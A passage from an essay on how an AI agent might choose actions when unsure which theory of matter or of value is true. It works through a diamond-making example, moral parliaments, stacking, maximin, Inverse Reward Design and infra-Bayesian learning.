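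So agreement among ontologies is not spurious in Mongin's sense, at least where the theory determines what counts as diamond. The argument fails where the translation could be wrong even if the theory is right. Suppose A's delegate counts carbon-14 as part of diamond and B's does not, although either answer is possible under either theory. After a high reading, the weight on A's delegate rises to 0.9, and the machine becomes much more inclined to count carbon-14, even though the reading has no bearing on what the designers meant. This part of the bet is like the one between Alice and Bob, since the delegate that predicts better gets its way on an unrelated question.

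The remedy is to appoint a delegate for each combination of theory and definition. Two theories and two definitions give four delegates, each with a starting weight of 0.25 if the questions are independent. After a high reading, the two delegates for A have 0.45 each and the two for B have 0.05 each. The definition that includes carbon-14 still has half the weight. On the question of carbon-14, the machine now combines beliefs and values separately, much as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recommend, while keeping each theory's predictions together with what the theory implies about crystals.

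People who disagree may also have private information. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because Alice might reasonably take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has seen something she hasn't. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the restricted form of unanimity, which can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. Imagined delegates largely avoid these difficulties. They all see the same readings, and A's delegate represents what the machine should expect if A is true, so the opinions of B's delegate are irrelevant to it. If the designers trained the delegates separately on different data, the delegates would have to share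 that data before bargaining.

### Ethical theories that predict facts

Podgorski argues in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* that ethical theories sometimes imply something about the facts. If so, the contrast with ethics is less sharp. Suppose he knows that his friend Ulrikke is wiser than he is and spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she considers worthiest. If relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, he should expect to find her at the homeless shelter. If it is overthrowing the owners of the means of production, she is more likely to be plotting with the local communists. Someone who believes in a perfectly good creator is in a similar position, because what the creator would have made depends on what is good.

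In Podgorski's main example, a woman called Heloise receives a sealed box from an angel. The angel knows what is good, never lies, and says that opening the box will cause something very good. The box contains one of two rare animals, an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise is evenly divided between two theories of value. On one, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and on the other these values are reversed. She should obviously open the box. But she gives each animal a probability of one half, so opening it has an expected value of −0.5 on both theories. She should therefore leave it closed according to both My Favourite Theory and the usual form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

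If a devil brings the box and honestly promises something very bad, Heloise's credences about the theories and the animals stay the same, so these rules cannot distinguish the two gifts. Podgorski proposes evaluating each theory using the probabilities she would have if that theory were true. The angel's box then certainly contains an azzip if azzips are good and a buzzip if buzzips are good. Opening it is worth 1 on both theories, while opening the devil's box is worth −2.

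This case reverses the usual worry about unanimity. Delegates who shared Heloise's overall beliefs about the animals would wrongly refuse the angel's gift, agreeing only because they shared factual beliefs that neither should use. If each delegate used its own theory's probabilities instead, they would disagree about what the box contains but agree to open it. Averaging across ontologies already works this way, because each expectation $\mathbb{E}_i$ uses ontology $i$'s own predictions. Podgorski's correction makes the rule for ethical theories work the same way.

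A moral parliament can therefore contain legitimate bets too. Suppose Podgorski gives equal credence to the two views about the worthiest cause, and Ulrikke chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. Finding her at the shelter should raise to 0.8 his credence in the view that favours relieving poverty. That view's delegate gains weight because its prediction came true. Her choice is evidence about ethics, so this isn't a fiction of the kind Critch described. Gustafsson acknowledges that his case of the new paper also relies on this kind of dependence.

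A bet between delegates is sound if the observation is more probable under one theory than under the other. This applies to theories of both matter and morality, but theories of matter meet the condition more often because experiments can test them. Ethical theories meet it mainly through the judgement of people like Ulrikke. Delegates for two ontologies that predict the same observations have nothing to bet on, and their relative weights never change, however much they disagree about the amount of diamond.

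## When the candidates overlap or are all false

In the diamond example, exactly one of the three theories is true. Most of the rules discussed so far make a similar assumption, which may not hold for a real list of ontologies. Chemistry and nuclear physics, for example, both describe a diamond correctly. In 1900, every theory a programmer could have written down was wrong about what a carbon atom is.

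### Counting one world three times

Suppose theory A is a theory of chemistry, a nuclear theory explains why its atoms bond as they do, and a quark theory explains the nuclei. The machine is sure that the three are true or false together, so each has a credence of 0.40, and they agree about the yields of all four processes. A programmer lists them as separate candidates alongside B and C. The credences now total 1.80, so the programmer divides each by 1.80. The three related theories together get 0.67, B gets 0.19 and C gets 0.14. Process a then scores 6.7, the safe process h scores 6 and process g scores 5.6. A machine that averages therefore runs a instead of g, although it has learned nothing new about matter.

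Levels of description don't exclude each other, so if A's world is described at three levels, each description keeps A's full credence. An average over them then counts A's world three times, and in a parliament it would have three delegations. This differs from the splitting problem for My Favourite Theory, in which rival versions of A divide its credence and an average over them stays the same.

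The remedy is to assign credence to possible worlds rather than to descriptions of them, but the machine must then work out which descriptions are compatible. De Blanc expects two models of the same reality to resemble it, and therefore to resemble each other. If the machine can translate states from one model to the other and back with little loss, that is some evidence that both describe the same world. This evidence isn't conclusive, because his four-cell and five-cell corridors also map onto each other fairly well, even though a corridor can't have both four cells and five.

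Overlapping descriptions cause a different problem for committing, which favors the vaguer ones. If the nuclear theory implies the chemical one, the nuclear theory can't be more probable, and it is usually less probable because it could be wrong about nuclei while the chemistry is right. A machine that commits to the most probable description would therefore choose chemistry over nuclear physics. If the list included an even vaguer claim, such as that matter has parts that bind together, the machine would choose that instead. This claim is almost certainly true, but the machine couldn't use it to predict how much diamond a process makes.

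Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because each of its candidates is a complete program that gives a probability to every observation. A program that spreads its probability over many outcomes scores worse than an equally long program that correctly predicts what happens. Ranking ontologies by probability makes sense only if they all make predictions about the same things.

A realistic diamond maker probably wouldn't choose a single level. Arbital describes an agent with a multi-level map, which thinks about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering, while knowing in principle that the wings consist of atoms. The agent's goal would have to work at every level, including levels the agent has only partly filled in. According to the article, nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even for an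 agent with unlimited computing power. The article suggests starting with two-level maps, perhaps for simple adding circuits.

According to Arbital, a diamond maker would probably face this problem long before it discovers new physics. Even finding a more efficient way to represent diamond could cause its utility function to check the wrong part of the model for diamond.

### Lists that leave out the truth

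Statisticians call a list of models M-closed if the true process that generates the data is on the list, even if nobody knows which model it is. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways the truth can be missing from the list. In the M-complete case, researchers have a fuller model that they believe, but they use the list because it is easier to compute with or explain. In the M-open case, they know the truth isn't on the list and can't write it down. A list of theories of matter is probably M-open, but the loss bounds for single models and mixtures assume an M-closed list.

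Bayes's rule still produces credences that add up to 1 when every model is false. As data accumulate, these credences normally concentrate on the model closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls averaging models by these credences "soft model selection", because the average spreads its weight over several models only while the data have not yet distinguished them.

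Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two circles, but each candidate model assigns a point to the class if it lies inside one particular circle. A majority vote of the three models classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging instead shifts its weight towards the circle with the fewest errors, so its accuracy falls as the amount of data grows. The weight would eventually shift to the better of two models even if their error rates were 20 and 19.99 per cent.

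The effect is very large even with a single coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only two candidates for its probability of heads are 0.2 and 0.8, and they start with equal credence. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so after $H$ heads and $T$ tails the odds are $4^{H-T}$. A 55 to 45 split, which is fairly typical for 100 flips, gives odds of about a million to one for one of the false candidates. About 37 per cent of runs are at least this uneven. The median odds are about 4,000 to one, and only 8 per cent of runs end with the candidates level.

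After 55 heads, the agent expects heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.8. It would pay 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, and would lose an average of 25 cents per bet. An equal blend of the candidates gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is the true probability.

Further flips don't help. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails keeps drifting away from zero and back, so the agent becomes almost certain of one candidate, then of the other, and so on forever. With nearly all the weight on one candidate, averaging hardly counts as hedging, and the agent acts much as it would if it had committed to that candidate.

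The Bayesian average assumes that someone chose one of two biased coins at the start and used it for every flip, whereas the equal blend assumes that someone chose again before each flip. Minka's solution is to apply Bayes's rule to combinations of models. For the coin, this means giving some credence to every possible blend. After enough flips, the credence concentrates near the equal blend.

### Choosing weights by predictive success

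Stacking chooses the blend more directly. For each observation $y_i$, it fits every model to the rest of the data, written $y_{-i}$, and records the probability that the model then gives to $y_i$. It chooses the weights that maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k} w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If the coin has landed heads 55 times in 100, stacking gives the 0.8 candidate a weight of about 0.58, and the blend predicts heads with probability 0.55.

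In one test by Yao and colleagues, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates are curves of the same shape centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging settles on the curve at 3. Stacking keeps a mixture and predicts new data better except in very small samples. But no mixture can reproduce the true curve, because combining curves with different centres makes the result too wide. Yoo (2018) points out more generally, in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, that a weighted sum of models can't recover a truth that arises in some other way.

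They also added more and more copies of the curve at 4. Each copy gave that curve a larger share of the Bayesian average and made the average's predictions worse, much as the extra descriptions of theory A did for the diamond machine. The stacked blend stayed the same apart from small numerical errors, because copying a model doesn't make any new blends possible.

Weights chosen for prediction guide action well when the agent needs only the prediction, as when it bets on the coin, but less well when the models also determine what has value. A weight of 0.5 on a false theory is not a credence of 0.5 in it, so it is unclear why the agent should multiply that weight by the theory's translated utility. Suppose two ontologies predict the same observations, but only the first counts grey crystal as diamond. Every division of weight between them predicts equally well, so the agent could value a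 tonne of grey crystal at anything from nothing to as much as a tonne of diamond.

Stacking also measures success only on the kinds of data already collected. If the machine has always run its furnace at moderate temperatures and process g needs much higher ones, the weights are weak evidence about which theory to trust for g.

One could instead choose the weights by how well decisions based on them would have turned out. Yao and colleagues let the score depend on the application. In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), the astronomer David Hogg says physics can never reach the one True model of the universe, and that the "best" model might depend on prediction, explanation or even "our utility". But a diamond machine could use such a score only if it already knew how much diamond its past decisions had produced.

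### Choosing for the worst model

Another approach is to drop the weights and choose the policy with the best worst result:

$$\max_x\ \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_i[u_i\mid x].$$

In the diamond example, this maximin rule selects h, which guarantees 6 tonnes. Extra descriptions of theory A make no difference, because repeating a column of the table doesn't change any policy's worst result.

Maximin requires more comparison between theories than averaging does, because it depends on where each theory's zero lies. If the translation into C set its zero 10 tonnes higher, every entry in C's column would fall by 10. The worst result for h would become −4, the worst for a and b would become −10, and the worst for g would still be 0. Maximin would then select process g.

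*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early application of worst-case reasoning to things missing from a designer's ontology. It describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she doesn't think of lava. The robot treats her function as evidence about what she really wants. It assumes that she was likely to write a function that led to good results in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so her function gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

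A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. If it thinks a patch of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and it plans using the average, it will treat the patch as worth zero and cross it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning and tested the combination in a small grid world called Lavaland. In two versions, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the other two, it had only raw sensory features, and Alice had built no indicator for lava.

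In one Lavaland example, a robot that took Alice's function literally drove through the lava, while the risk-averse robot went around it. In another, one sensor classified some patches as grass and a second classified them as the target, although their readings had always matched in training. The literal robot drove to these patches, while the risk-averse robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

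A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists several ways to calculate a risk-averse policy. The robot can maximize the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole route, or it can compare each state with a fixed baseline. The baseline addresses the problem of where the zero lies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their inference gives the same answer if one shifts every route's features by the same amount. The robot therefore can't learn this from Alice's reward function, even though its worst-case choice may depend on it.

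### Hypotheses that leave something open

A robot in Lavaland could in principle have the true reward function on its list, but a real-world agent is part of its environment and can't contain a complete model of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a sequence of flips comes from a coin with a fixed bias, when the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. It corrects itself slowly, and the next run is twice as long.

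Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents in this position. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that captures the agent's claimed knowledge and leaves the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that a process yields between 5 and 7 tonnes, with no probability assigned to any particular yield. The agent values a policy at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

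Gelb shows how a set can protect an agent from a better predictor. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and its opponent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, thinks his chance of being right is one half, so he accepts. But Omega knows the answers and Bob's guesses, and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid's hypothesis is a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she refuses.

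An infra-Bayesian agent can still use credences where it has them. If it has a credence $p_i$ in each set $\Psi_i$, it gives policy $x$ the value

$$V(x)=\sum_i p_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}_\mu[u\mid x].$$

Suppose the diamond machine gives 0.40 to theory A and 0.60 to the hypothesis that either B or C is true, with no credences to divide the 0.60 between them. It hedges between A and the second hypothesis by averaging, and within the second it guards against the worst case. Process h then scores 6, process a scores 4, and b and g score zero because each fails under B or under C.

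Sets also give a better account of overlapping descriptions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) counts a model as true if the environment never does anything the model rules out, so several models can be true at once. A chemical theory might guarantee only that process h yields at least 6 tonnes, while a nuclear theory also guarantees that process a yields 10. Both can be true, and the machine doesn't have to choose the vaguer one just because it is more probable. Once the machine has learned that the nuclear theory holds, it does better to rely on the larger guarantee.

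Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best guarantee available under a true model. For both finite-state reinforcement learning and a linear problem, they give learning methods whose total regret over $T$ decisions grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. These methods would take too much computation to run in practice.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives an efficient method for a version of the linear problem in which hidden linear equations limit the average outcomes an adversary can choose after the agent acts. In a simplified version of the method, the agent starts with a small set of outcomes that it thinks the adversary can choose, and picks the action with the best worst case over that set. It repeats the action many times and enlarges the set if the average result falls outside it. Because the set starts too small, the agent is optimistic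 about which hypothesis is true, although it is pessimistic about what each hypothesis leaves open. The full method runs in polynomial time with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, and no method can improve on that rate. But the paper also shows that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

### The cost of caution

An agent that uses maximin can be too cautious. In the original table, maximin selects process h even if g would make 40,000 tonnes under C. A worse problem arises if the machine adds a theory under which every process fails. The worst result of every process is then zero, so maximin gives the machine no reason to prefer h to any other process.

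In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a simple learning agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and guards against both possibilities. The table compares its median total regret with that of Bayesian agents that maximize expected reward.

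| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution helps a great deal when the Bayesian agent wrongly expects a safe world. It makes no difference to the median when that agent rightly expects a risky world, and worsens it by about 39 units when the agent rightly expects a safe one. The experiment shows little about lists of candidates that leave out the true one, because every world in it is either safe or risky and both agents consider both possibilities. A Bayesian agent less confident that the world was safe would also have done better in the risky worlds.

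Giving credences to separate hypotheses solves the problem of the hopeless theory, because that theory then affects every policy's score equally. Appel and Kosoy answer the broader charge of timidity by pointing out that an agent with low regret under every model on its list will also exploit a friendly environment. Its average reward will eventually be at least about as high as the best guarantee offered by any true model. If a precise theory that guarantees 10 tonnes from process a is true and on the list, the agent won't settle for 6.

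This reply is convincing for a machine that runs many batches and can recover from failures, but less helpful for one that must choose a single batch, since the guarantee concerns an average over many decisions. The strength of the reply also depends on how much the hypotheses leave open. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that one option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary may change these probabilities at every step. The agent always chooses the second option, even if the first keeps paying more. That is reasonable if an adversary really controls the payments, but it would be wasteful if the only unknown were an unmeasured constant of nature.

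### Moral theories that overlap or are all mistaken

Ethical theories can overlap much as levels of physical description do. A rule against lying might be a basic principle, or utilitarians might endorse it because lies usually do harm. Someone who lists the utilitarian version of the rule beside utilitarianism, with full credence in each, counts one moral outlook twice. This double counting is often harder to notice in ethics, because philosophers disagree about which rules follow from which theories.

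It also seems quite likely that philosophers haven't written down the true moral theory, if there is one. Stacking would then need a record of correct moral verdicts to score the theories against. One could use people's firm judgements about particular cases, but defenders of a theory that rejects many of those judgements would reasonably object to this test.

The Jansenist rule of avoiding any act that might be wrong is a kind of worst-case rule, with a weakness similar to maximin's. If every available act is wrong on some theory, the rule gives no guidance. Comparing how wrong each act would be requires the theories to share both a scale and a zero.

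Hedging among false ontologies is also safer than hedging among false ethical theories. A false theory of matter that has passed many experimental tests is probably close to the truth about familiar objects, so a compromise among several such theories is likely to work reasonably well in familiar conditions. No comparable experiments have ruled out the worst ethical theories. If every theory on someone's list is wrong about the same case, averaging them, taking a vote among them or guarding against the worst of them will not correct the mistake.
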